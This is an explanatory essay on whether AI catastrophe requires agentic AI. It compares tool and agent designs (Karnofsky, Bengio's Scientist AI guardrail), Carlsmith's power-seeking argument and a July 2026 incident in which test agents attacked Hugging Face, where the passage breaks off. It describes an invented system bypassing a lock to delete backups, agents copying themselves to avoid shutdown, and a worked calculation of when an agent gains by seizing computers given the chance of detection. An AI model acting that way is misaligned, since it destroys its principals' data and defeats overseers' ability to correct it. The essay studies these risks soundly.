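# Does catastrophe from AI require an AI agent? Harm from agents and harm from tools in human hands

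## What is being asked: agency, tools and levels of harm

Much of the writing on AI catastrophe is about systems that form their own plans and carry them out against the wishes of the people who built them. But many AI systems only rank, predict, design or advise, and a person decides what happens next. Does a catastrophe require an AI that pursues goals, or could people do as much damage with AI that only responds to them?

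Two invented cases show the difference between harm from an agent and harm from a tool. In the first, a company tells an AI system to cut its computing bill but leave the backups alone. Overnight, the system finds that the backups are the largest expense, bypasses the lock on them and deletes them. In the second, a benefits office uses a program that only scores each family's risk of fraud. Officials, who rarely open a file, stop payments to every family above a cut-off score and demand repayment of years of benefits, and some of the families lose their homes.

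A policy of building only AI that cannot act would save the backups from the cost-cutting system. It would not protect the families, because the fraud score never had any power to act. Protecting them requires changing the score, the office, or what the office may do with a score.

### What makes a system an agent

Agency here means the capacity to choose and carry out actions toward a goal on the basis of a model of the world. It comes in degrees. A thermostat has next to none: its model of the world is one temperature and its repertoire is on and off. A chess program has more, though only inside the board. A system that works for hours on unfamiliar software, trying one repair after another, has more again. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe growing agency roughly as the ability to take sequences of actions toward longer-horizon goals without human supervision.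 An AI agent, then, is an AI system that takes sequences of actions toward a goal with little human direction at each step. (Joseph Carlsmith's definition of the dangerous kind also requires that the system understand what power over people would gain it.)

Philosophers disagree about what agency consists in. Some hold that an agent has internal states that represent how things are, internal states that represent how it would like them to be, and a way of acting on the two together. Many add intentions as a separate requirement, since a person can want a cigarette all day without ever planning to smoke one. So a system could represent the world in detail, and even rank possible outcomes, but still lack whatever turns a ranking into action.

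Daniel Dennett defined agency by prediction instead. On his account, a thing is an agent if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as rational, whatever goes on inside it. We work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expect it to do whatever serves those wants. A sensible opponent of a chess program, for example, assumes that it wants to win and will see a fork, rather than tracing its code. In a passage that Stephen Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett leaves open whether a computer can have thoughts or desires but insists that some computers are "intentional systems", because this method predicts their behaviour most efficiently.

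On both views, the invented system that deleted the backups is an agent and the invented fraud score is a tool. Saying that the score "wants to catch cheats" predicts nothing more than saying that it "applies this formula". The disagreement matters for systems that nobody has yet seen in action. If agency consists in inner states, engineers can look for the goal-forming parts before release, or leave them out. On a strict reading of Dennett, only behaviour can settle whether a system is an agent. That seems too strict, since engineers who train a system by reward already choose much of what it will come to pursue. His test has another weakness as a guide to danger, which is that a description that fits everything a system has done so far may fail in the unfamiliar settings that people worry about.

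### Tools, misuse, accidents and structure

A tool is an AI system that returns an answer, score, design or prediction and leaves the action to people. Whether a system is a tool depends more on how it is set up than on its software. The same language model is a tool when it answers a question in a chat window and an agent when someone connects it to a computer's command line and lets it run commands.

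By 2019 analysts commonly sorted harm from AI into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this missed a good deal, because analysts using these categories look at the last step before the harm for a bad user or a careless engineer. They added structural risk, in which a technology changes everyone's situation so that competent people who mean no harm make dangerous choices.

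Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the First World War. According to one prominent account, Europe's interlocking railway timetables meant that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start the war and widen it. Historians still dispute this account, but if it is right, nobody misused the railways, which worked as designed, and a different general in one of the capitals would probably not have changed much. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep is more useful than asking what set it off.

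In their AI example, better data processing could let one state track another's nuclear missiles and submarines closely enough to destroy them in a first strike. The threatened state then has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive. The resulting war could be fought without autonomous weapons or any other AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is, but it is a route from a pure prediction tool to a catastrophe in which the only agents are people and their governments.

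For the question of agency, it helps to define misuse narrowly, as harm that a person or institution intends and that an AI system, working as told, helps to bring about. Structural harm comes from the combined effect of many people and institutions using AI, with no single culprit or malfunction. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described it in almost the same way in a discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, writing that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". Negligence, which also came up in that discussion, falls into a gap between these categories. A firm that releases a system it had good reason to distrust intends no harm, but "accident" understates its blame. The benefits office falls into the same gap, because it did not set out to ruin honest families but somebody is certainly to blame.

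We cannot infer from any of these categories whether the system was an agent. An accident can involve a tool, as with a misread scan, or an agent, as with the deleted backups. A criminal can misuse a program that only returns the design of a poison, or an agent that carries out an entire theft. So evidence that misuse is dangerous does not by itself show that agency is unnecessary, because the criminal may have used an agent.

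### How bad, and for how long

Serious harm means grave injury to many people, such as wrongful detention or financial ruin, that falls short of catastrophe. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a great war, famine or mass persecution, from which humanity could still recover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) mentions a rough threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

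An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, distinguishes three forms. The first is extinction. In the second, unrecoverable collapse, people survive but can never rebuild civilisation. The third is unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Ord described such a world to the interviewer Andy Fitch as one "in chains", where a totalitarian regime has risen to global power and holds people in extremely constrained lives. He granted that this may sound technologically impossible for now, but added that not much would need to change from some present trends. This third form can also be called "durable dystopia", an oppressive order that lasts so long that recovery is practically impossible. It deserves particular attention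 in a debate about tools because it requires rulers whom nobody can remove, but does not require anyone to kill everyone.

Each step up in the level of harm needs a separate argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out one typical sequence: a hazard involving AI has real effects, the effects spread, nobody stops them, a disaster on the scale of civilisation follows, and recovery fails. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster does not by itself imply that everyone dies. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people can do severe harm through systems with little autonomy, but warn against treating evidence of serious harm as evidence of a complete path to extinction. Both points seem right, though writers on either side of the debate tend to consider only one of them. The paper's endpoints differ slightly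 from Ord's because they include permanent disempowerment, in which people lose their say over the future but might remain quite comfortable.

Less severe harm can still make more severe harm more likely. Ord treats war between great powers as a risk factor in this sense. In the interview with Fitch, he guessed that ruling out such a war would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. A tool that made such a war more likely would therefore add to existential risk, even if no plausible war could itself wipe out humanity.

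### Three claims instead of one

"Agency is necessary" is really three claims:

- AI cannot cause serious harm unless it is an agent.
- AI cannot cause a catastrophe unless it is an agent.
- AI cannot cause an existential catastrophe unless it is an agent.

"Cause" here includes helping people to bring the harm about. Each claim covers every case at its level, so one sound counterexample refutes it. But the counterexample does its work only at that level. A real benefits office like the invented one would refute the claim about serious harm and leave the other two exactly where they were. (Chin counts existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones. On that usage an existential case would refute the claim about catastrophe as well.)

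In a sound counterexample, the harm must reach the level in question, the system must be a tool, and the tool must have made a real difference. The case of a dictator who used AI to fill camps would not qualify if he would have filled the same camps with a card index.

Historical cases can serve as counterexamples for serious harm and catastrophe. History cannot supply them for existential catastrophe because, as Ord points out, nobody would get another chance to learn from one. A counterexample there has to be a hypothetical scenario, and it is convincing only if each step could plausibly happen. Showing that catastrophe does not require an agent is also a modest result, because agents could still account for most of the danger.

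All three claims are trivially true if "agency" means agency anywhere in the combined system of people and machines. Harm from AI always involves agency in that sense, because officials, generals and presidents are agents, and by many accounts so are ministries and armies. The benefits office and its program, taken together, have a goal and a model of the families and act on both. The claim worth arguing about is that the agency is in the AI, and pointing to the officials does not support that claim.

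Real cases will often be mixed. Chin treats the source of harm as a spectrum, with humans at one end, AI at the other and combinations in between. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Chin identifies humans as the source, since a malicious person uses a capable model to attack more effectively.

Five questions help to place a case:

1. **Who set the aim and made the plan?** These can come apart. The company wanted a smaller bill, but the plan to delete the backups was the system's own.
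2. **Who acted?** A program that prints a number has not stopped anyone's payments.
3. **What did the AI add?** The usual word is uplift: what an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. It may be skill, speed or simply the ability to process a million files with a staff of ten.
4. **Who could have stopped it?** A person may hold a veto on paper and never use it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it.
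5. **How large and how lasting was the harm?** This fixes the level, and so which of the three claims the case can test.

### A live disagreement

People who discuss AI in public disagree about where the danger lies. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast is a long-form interview series whose guests include many AI researchers and entrepreneurs. Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, along with the premises behind them, and a third compared and merged the results. This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk (106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral). The models then grouped arguments that relied on the same causal story.

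Twelve speakers described a misaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than people and with goals that conflict with theirs, eliminating humanity. Ten described self-improving AI escaping human control. Eight saw the danger in human misuse, because they considered AI systems tools without a will of their own. Seven saw it in concentrated power, with a few states or organisations using AI to monitor and subjugate everyone else. The same speaker can be counted under several stories, so these figures don't divide the speakers into separate camps.

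The figures are also not a poll of experts, since one host chose the guests, and language models read the material. Two doctoral students checked the reasoning extracted from thirty of the interview summaries and accepted 196 of 200 chains of argument without reservation. This is reassuring, but their check did not cover the later step of the analysis on which the speaker counts depend. The figures do show that informed people make all of these arguments.

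It seems that evidence could also shift this disagreement. Koçak and colleagues traced opposed arguments about existential risk back to their root disagreements. About 40% of these were about what causes what, 26% were about what will happen, and only 11% were about values.

The oddest result is that optimists and pessimists both told stories in which people direct the machines. All eight speakers who blamed human misuse were arguing for optimistic conclusions about existential risk, while the seven who feared concentrated power were arguing for pessimistic ones. The optimists took human direction as a reason to doubt that AI itself will turn on humanity, while the pessimists thought it could let a few people control everyone else, perhaps permanently.

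## Two designs for AI without agency: Karnofsky's tool AI and Bengio's Scientist AI

If the danger of AI lies in its agency, one remedy is to build very capable systems without it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in 2012, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has been developing a much more technical version since 2025. Both mainly wanted to prevent an AI system from pursuing goals against people's wishes. Their designs still leave people free to act on whatever the system reports, which makes the designs a good test of how much protection comes from removing agency.

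### Compute and report, or compute and execute

Karnofsky made his argument in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that expected superintelligent AI and was trying to work out how to give it safe goals. He objected that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent, although every application he knew of could easily run as a tool. The discussion post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage.

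His main example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ignore it or change the settings. Nothing in the program depends on the driver following the route, so tricking anyone would serve no purpose.

Put generally, a program that works as an agent has two steps:

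1. Calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D.
2. Execute A.

A tool does the same calculation but then reports the result: what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions scored well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculation from execution in almost any modern software, and so could always write the reporting version. He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

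He distinguished this from an "oracle", the question-answering AI that the institute had sometimes discussed. In those discussions, the oracle was an agent locked in a box, or an agent whose goal was to answer helpfully. A tool doesn't need a box because it has no goal that escaping would help it achieve. If more data would improve its answer, it prints a suggestion to collect some.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, had already rejected a similar idea in his essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, which Karnofsky quotes. He argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what to learn, which evidence to use and which of countless possible answers to give. He reasoned that a random process would almost never produce a brilliant answer, so something in the machine must be strongly directing it towards one. Karnofsky found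 this vague and pointed out that ordinary software already optimises without wanting anything.

Karnofsky seems right about route planners, whose programmers fixed the search method in advance. Yudkowsky's point is stronger for a system that works out its own method. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes such a case in *Superintelligence*, in a passage the writer Gwern Branwen quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Software that plans how to conduct a difficult search might produce a plan that starts with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt it. If it carried out that plan, the program would be acting before it had reported anything, and Karnofsky's two steps would no longer be separate.

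Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, raised a different problem in *Tools versus agents*. He imagined someone asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. If the tool clearly labelled one plan as killing everyone and another as curing every disease, people would pick the cure. But a real plan would look like a series of commands to type, laboratories to fund and emails to send to politicians, and nobody could tell where it led without relying on the tool's summary. The programmers therefore need a rule for what makes a good summary, and a bad rule can be as dangerous as a bad goal. For example, if the rule is that people in the future would agree that the summary was good, a plan that ends by rewiring people's minds until they agree would score very well.

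Armstrong also noticed that a plan is unlikely to reach its goal if people would abandon it halfway. A tool that accounts for this will favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. He concluded that a tool was slightly safer than an agent, "but not by much".

Much of this depends on what the program scores. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one reader objected that a tool only has to report correctly which plans have the highest values of P. It could report which bridge would be sturdiest if someone built it, rather than which proposal would most reliably get people to build a sturdy bridge. A program that scores its proposals by their effect on the reader is already selecting for influence over people, so "tool" is a misleading name for it. Leaving that effect out of the score removes most of Armstrong's worry about seductive plans, but some plans may still be too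 complicated for people to follow.

### Do people keep using tools?

A safe design protects people only if they use it. Gwern argues that people will abandon tools for agents because agents are more useful and learn better.

The argument about usefulness is that a person who has to approve each decision becomes the bottleneck as the machine gets faster. If human approval takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. (In general, if people account for a fraction h of the original time, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/h.) Human checks can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 mistakes by the human partners increasingly decided games, some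 as trivial as a misplaced click.

His more unusual argument is that a program learns faster if it can choose what to look at next. Suppose it has to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe doses of a drug, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within a thousandth. With examples drawn at random, it needs on the order of a thousand. If it can choose which dose to test, it needs only about ten, because each result can halve the remaining range and ten halvings divide it by 1,024. The Go program AlphaGo shows a similar advantage. Records of human games brought it to professional level, and playing against itself then made it better than any human.

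Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can decide to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool, so it can match any tool and will do better whenever acting helps. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also covers only performance. An agent that could behave like a tool is still less safe than a tool, because it might act instead.

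The learning argument seems weaker as a case against Karnofsky. Choosing which example to study next is a much more limited kind of agency than moving money or deleting files. A laboratory could let a program choose its own training examples without giving it access to anything else. Even if Gwern is right that the most capable systems will make many choices, nobody has to give them access to money or files.

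Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In Gwern's summary, narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency. Under Drexler's alternative, "comprehensive AI services", general ability would come from many systems that each do one bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and no single system would need long-term goals of its own. Bostrom had already objected that a modern economy contains too many tasks, and that they change too quickly, for special-purpose software to cover them all. Drexler answered that developing new services could itself be a service. That is a reasonable answer about what such a collection could do, but it is less clear why a customer who wants a whole job done would put the services together personally when an agent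 could do that too.

By 2026 the forecast that tools would be the default looks wrong. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents, which plan and act across almost all the tasks that people do. Companies now sell agents that write, run and repair code with little supervision. Gwern cites an earlier example of the commercial pressure toward agents. YouTube had a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next, and replaced it with one that used reinforcement learning to learn where its recommendations led viewers over time. The work's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

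Karnofsky was right about the narrower claim that calculation can usually be separated from execution, but many customers are paying for the execution.

### How Scientist AI works

Bengio's proposal goes further than removing an agent's last step, because he thinks current training methods can give a system goals that nobody intended. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also learn human drives such as self-preservation. Training on people's ratings then rewards it for whatever impresses the raters. Even a system that only produces text could therefore choose its words to achieve a goal.

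In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to match its probabilities to the data has no such preference, but it would have one if its designers artificially gave one category double weight. By this test, even the fraud score at the invented benefits office would be slightly goal-directed if its designers had counted a missed cheat as twice as bad as a false accusation.

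Bengio and his colleagues argue that an AI system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to it). Their design, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, removes the goal-directedness and limits the affordances to reporting probabilities. It consists of a world model and an inference machine.

The world model proposes theories about what causes what. Each theory T gets a weight according to how short it is and how well it explains the data D:

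weight of T ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(D | T)

Each additional bit halves a theory's starting weight, so a theory that is ten bits longer starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. This is also part of the defence against hidden agents, because a theory that contains instructions for a secret goal has to be longer, and it loses weight unless the extra length helps to explain the data.

The inference machine takes a question X and estimates the probability of an answer Y. Ideally it would ask what each theory implies and average the results, using the weights after scaling them to add up to 1:

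P(Y | X, D) = sum over all T of P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Nobody can add up every possible theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum. The world model can generate as many practice examples for it as the available computing power allows. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page of code but playing well takes a large network. They also cite AlphaGo as evidence, since it became superhuman by practising on games generated from the rules. This is compatible with Gwern's reading. A program can learn by trying things out without acting on the outside world, provided it has the rules. Nobody has a page of rules for economies, diseases or computer networks, so the world model has to infer them.

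Two further features are meant to keep the system honest and free of goals. It treats a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and separately estimates whether the sentence is true. It also keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a long-term plan.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that even an honest answer becomes one of the causes of the events it describes once somebody acts on it. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is 5%, but a published forecast of 90% would start a run and make failure 90% likely. Both forecasts would be accurate, so the predictor's choice between them would determine how likely the bank is to fail.

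The 2025 proposal is to ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. This removes the predictor's influence, but the reader gets a forecast for a world in which they didn't read it. The 2026 paper on oracles proposes reporting all the consistent answers. That seems more useful in the bank example, because it would show the regulator that the outcome depends on what gets published.

### A guardrail with numbers

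Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI in research and as a guardrail for agents. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks it if that probability is above a threshold.

*AI Safety* (2026), an outside account of the design, gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose the patch is for a hospital's servers and the harm being assessed is that the patient monitors go down. Two theories fit the hospital's records. Theory A is that the monitors run separately from the servers, and theory B is that the two share a component. Theory A is three bits shorter, so it starts with eight times the weight of theory B, but theory B better explains an odd outage in last month's logs.

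| Theory | Starting weight | Probability of the logs | Weight after the logs | Probability of harm from the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: separate | 8 | 0.02 | 2/3 | 0.1% |
| B: shared component | 1 | 0.08 | 1/3 | 6% |

The weights after the logs are the products of the second and third columns, 0.16 and 0.08, scaled to add up to 1. The estimated probability of harm is 2/3 × 0.1% + 1/3 × 6%, or about 2.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks the patch. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would have estimated 0.1% and allowed it. The main reason for averaging is that a less likely theory can still account for nearly all of the risk.

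A fixed threshold doesn't account for the danger of doing nothing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the design, which compares the odds of harm if the system goes ahead with the odds if it abstains. The guardrail intervenes when the logarithm of the first exceeds the logarithm of the second by more than a limit, α. Suppose the hospital sets α at 0.69, which allows the odds of harm to double at most. If the monitors have a 0.5% chance of failing without the patch, the patch multiplies the odds by about 4.2. The difference in logarithms is 1.44, so the guardrail blocks the patch. If hackers are already exploiting the flaw and the risk without the patch is 1.5%, the patch multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. The difference is then 0.33, so the guardrail allows the patch.

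The estimate depends on which theories the world model proposes. If it never proposes theory B, the estimate falls to 0.1% and the guardrail approves a dangerous patch. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2025. They compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter, without ever being sure of having found them all. They suggest starting the system with all existing scientific theories and using a stricter threshold where its estimates are uncertain. They also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. That seems necessary, but it means that a weak guardrail cannot be relied on to contain a strong agent, so the non-agentic system has to keep up with the agents that companies are racing to improve.

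### From proposal to proof, but not yet to product

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in 2025 to develop these ideas. Its July 2026 paper with several universities advances the theory considerably but does not present a finished system.

The paper separates prediction from action more explicitly. A "Predictor" estimates probabilities, and any agency that an application needs goes into separate code, the "scaffold", which people can inspect. Training must also be "consequence-invariant", which means that developers may correct the Predictor for departing from what the data support, but may not reward or select it for what happened after somebody used its answers. LawZero's rule therefore forbids choosing between versions by their effects in use, which is a very common way for companies to improve their products. Gwern suspects that Google does this with Google Maps, testing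 variations on its users and keeping whatever increases traffic and advertising revenue. He therefore calls the program a "secret agent", even though its designers built it as a tool.

The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause more than a set level of harm even behind a guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the share of Predictors with the same training score that would be dangerous if training had favoured none of them over the others, taken at the score where that share is largest. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

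The hard part is showing that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a serious deception would take many mutually consistent false reassurances, which very few Predictors would produce by chance. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards the deception. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a measurement. They also concede that a Predictor might hold knowledge it cannot express in words, so its explanations might not reveal everything that affects its answers.

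Much engineering remains. There is no completed algorithm for separating what people claim from what is true, only a list of requirements. The paper also does not test whether current training methods can give the Predictor the abilities that the argument assumes. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, hostile questions, several Predictors that interact, or the safety of agents that people build around a Predictor. *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls around it, which seems sensible at this stage. The 2025 plan for the short term was to adapt an existing language model into a guardrail, which is much easier but relies on a model produced by the kind of training that Bengio distrusts.

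### How a predictor becomes an agent

Even a perfect Predictor can become part of an agent. Take the cost-cutting system from the opening section, and suppose that the company builds it from a Predictor and a short program:

1. The program gives the Predictor the current state of the company's computers and a list of possible commands.
2. For each command, it asks how likely the bill is to fall below the target by morning if it runs that command.
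3. It runs the command with the highest probability.
4. It records what happened, adds this to the next question and starts again.

The Predictor accurately estimates that switching off idle machines has a 35% chance of reaching the target and that deleting the backups has a 92% chance. The program deletes the backups because nobody asked whether the company would need them.

The Predictor still has no goal, no memory and no access to the computers. The program supplies all three, so together they form an AI agent, though inspecting the Predictor alone would not reveal one. In Karnofsky's terms, somebody has changed "report A" back to "execute A" and put the two steps in a loop.

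Bengio and colleagues described this conversion in 2025 and warned that it could happen by accident as well as on purpose. They also warned that asking the system for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents, including subgoals such as gaining power, even if nobody had trained it with a reward. For example, a plan that keeps the loop running may be more likely to succeed than one that lets somebody switch it off.

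Replacing a manager who reads the estimates with the loop changes some of the answers to the five questions from the opening section. The company still sets the aim, and the harm is the same if the backups are deleted. But the manager would have to order the deletion and might notice the word "backups" first. With the loop, the program gives the order and nobody looks until morning. The AI also adds more than good estimates, because it can now act on them all night.

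In practice the two arrangements can converge. Gwern points out that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers. If a manager approves every suggestion without reading it, the result is the same as in step 3, only slower.

LawZero's design puts a guardrail between steps 2 and 3. It could save the backups if someone had specified that lost data counts as harm. But the guardrail is also code, and whoever runs the loop can remove it.

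### People who misuse a truthful system

Karnofsky considered the possibility that people would deliberately build agents to gain power before their rivals did. He argued that programmers this reckless would also ignore any theory of safe goals, so the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair point against the Singularity Institute's research programme, but it leaves his own design dependent on outside security measures.

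Karnofsky's argument relies on the user to reject bad plans. He did not discuss users who leave the tool as it is and carry out a terrible plan themselves. If Armstrong's imaginary tool listed ways to kill everyone, a decent user would see that the question needs rewording, but another user might follow the list as instructions.

Bostrom saw this problem with oracles. In another passage that Gwern quotes, he warns that an oracle could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else, even if it worked as intended. One safeguard he considers is an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts that answering would have catastrophic consequences.

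Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that people could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons, produce propaganda tailored to particular voters, or work out how to suppress a political opposition. None of this requires the system to have goals or deceive its user. It is useful for these purposes because it is accurate. The 2026 safety theorem does not cover misuse.

Their main technical safeguard is close to Bostrom's. A second copy of the system estimates how likely an answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if the probability is too high. This could work well against a customer who types questions into a company's website and cannot change the code, but it would do little against someone who has stolen a copy of the model. It also would not restrain a government that runs the system itself, because its own officials would decide what counts as harm.

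Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone cannot deal with these risks. They also call for security around the system, legislation, legal incentives and international treaties. They think even those might fail and that hostile actors might turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent. They suggest that humanity may then need its own superintelligent agent for defence, if Scientist AI can first help researchers find out whether a safe one is possible.

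## Harm that no human ordered: the power-seeking argument and the Hugging Face break-in of 2026

Bengio's main reason for removing goals from AI is that an agent with the wrong goals could escape human control. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had set out the same worry step by step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which compares it with a nuclear meltdown. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but an AI agent whose goals conflict with people's might also try to stop them from undoing the harm, and might plan better than they do.

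### Three properties and six steps

The argument concerns systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which Carlsmith treats as much the same as agency, with an emphasis on making and carrying out plans. The third is strategic awareness, which means the system models the world well enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. As a rough test, the system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use those predictions when planning.

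AlphaGo plans, but it models only the game of Go. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not count as a planner in Carlsmith's sense unless it chooses its words to advance its own objective. A system that can only answer questions could count if it chose its answers to advance its own objective, which is close to Armstrong's worry about seductive plans.

Carlsmith argues that these properties could lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each step in his argument depends on the earlier ones, and each is open to a different objection.

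1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties. Carlsmith gave this a probability of about 65%. Besides the usual difficulty of forecasting, he worried that the concepts were muddled, and listed this among the likeliest ways for arguments like his to mislead.
2. People have strong incentives to build them. Against this, translating a text or classifying a protein seems to need no planning and no awareness of power, and specialised systems might cover the rest. Carlsmith adds that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. They might have expected driving to take a broad grasp of what is going on, but the self-driving cars of 2021 had little of it.
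3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power against their designers' intentions than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway. The objection is that designers control much of the training. They also have a commercial reason to get it right, since a system that ignores their intentions is often less useful to them.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. But power can be useful to an agent that never goes after it.
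5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. A critic can reply that people would notice a trillion dollars of damage and respond, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe. That isn't true by definition, because people could lose power and still live well. Carlsmith doesn't assume that humans should always keep power, and is concerned with AI systems that take it from them.

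Each step is conditional on the earlier ones, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gave every step 80% would give the whole argument only about 26%. Carlsmith put the probability at roughly 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022, but called the estimate highly unstable.

The doubt about whether people have an incentive to build agents has held up worst. Carlsmith wrote that he would take substantial comfort from finding that planning agents were no more useful than other systems for the tasks people care about. The market for agents suggests that they are more useful, which removes most of that comfort.

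### From useful to pursued

The argument depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same things along the way. An agent that proves theorems and an agent that sells shoes could both use more money and computing power, and neither can make progress once somebody has switched it off. Here, "power-seeking" means seeking such things because they help with almost any goal, which an agent can do without hating people or loving power.

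Carlsmith defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, so it is almost trivial that power is useful. The claim that money, influence and protection from shutdown count as power does need defending, but it seems hard to deny for an agent that operates in the real world.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that power is a useful means to most of the goals an AI might have from the claim that a superintelligent agent will pursue such means. The second claim is much less obvious, since many people know that a law degree would help them in almost any career but never pursue one.

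The same agent with the same goal may or may not seek power, depending on how well people are watching. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent has an 80% chance of completing its task by permitted means. Taking over extra computers would raise this to 95%, unless somebody notices and shuts the agent down. If there is a 30% chance that somebody notices, an agent that takes over the computers completes its task only 0.7 × 95%, or about 67%, of the time, so it does better by leaving them alone. If the chance is 10%, the figure rises to about 86%, and the agent does better by taking them over.

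Suppose the task is impossible by permitted means. An agent that cares only about the task would then do better to attempt any takeover that might work than to attempt none, however likely somebody is to notice. An agent that also cared about staying within its permissions might stop and report that the task was impossible. Developers choose much of what a system learns to care about, so the goals of real agents are not a random draw from all possible goals. People disagree about how reliably developers can train that restraint into an agent, and whether it will last when the agent has no permitted way to complete its task.

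### What agency adds to the danger

Carlsmith accepts that AI systems that don't seek power may cause a lot of harm. He thinks this harm is easier to limit, because they have only the power people gave them and won't try to keep it when people intervene. The officials in the invented benefits office could switch off their fraud score in an afternoon. A capable agent with a reason to keep running might copy itself elsewhere before it was shut down, or persuade someone that the shutdown was a mistake.

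Large crimes usually take many people, any of whom may refuse, back out or leak the plan. An agent that can carry out every step itself needs no human accomplices, which removes that protection. It can also keep going after the person who started it has changed their mind.

A hazard can persist without agency. Carlsmith notes that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison to power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, because they copy themselves. A virus can keep spreading long after its maker regrets making it, but it doesn't predict what the people fighting it will do and plan around them.

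### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Each agent was told that other approaches would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. It left out some of the safeguards in the customer versions to measure what the models could do without them.

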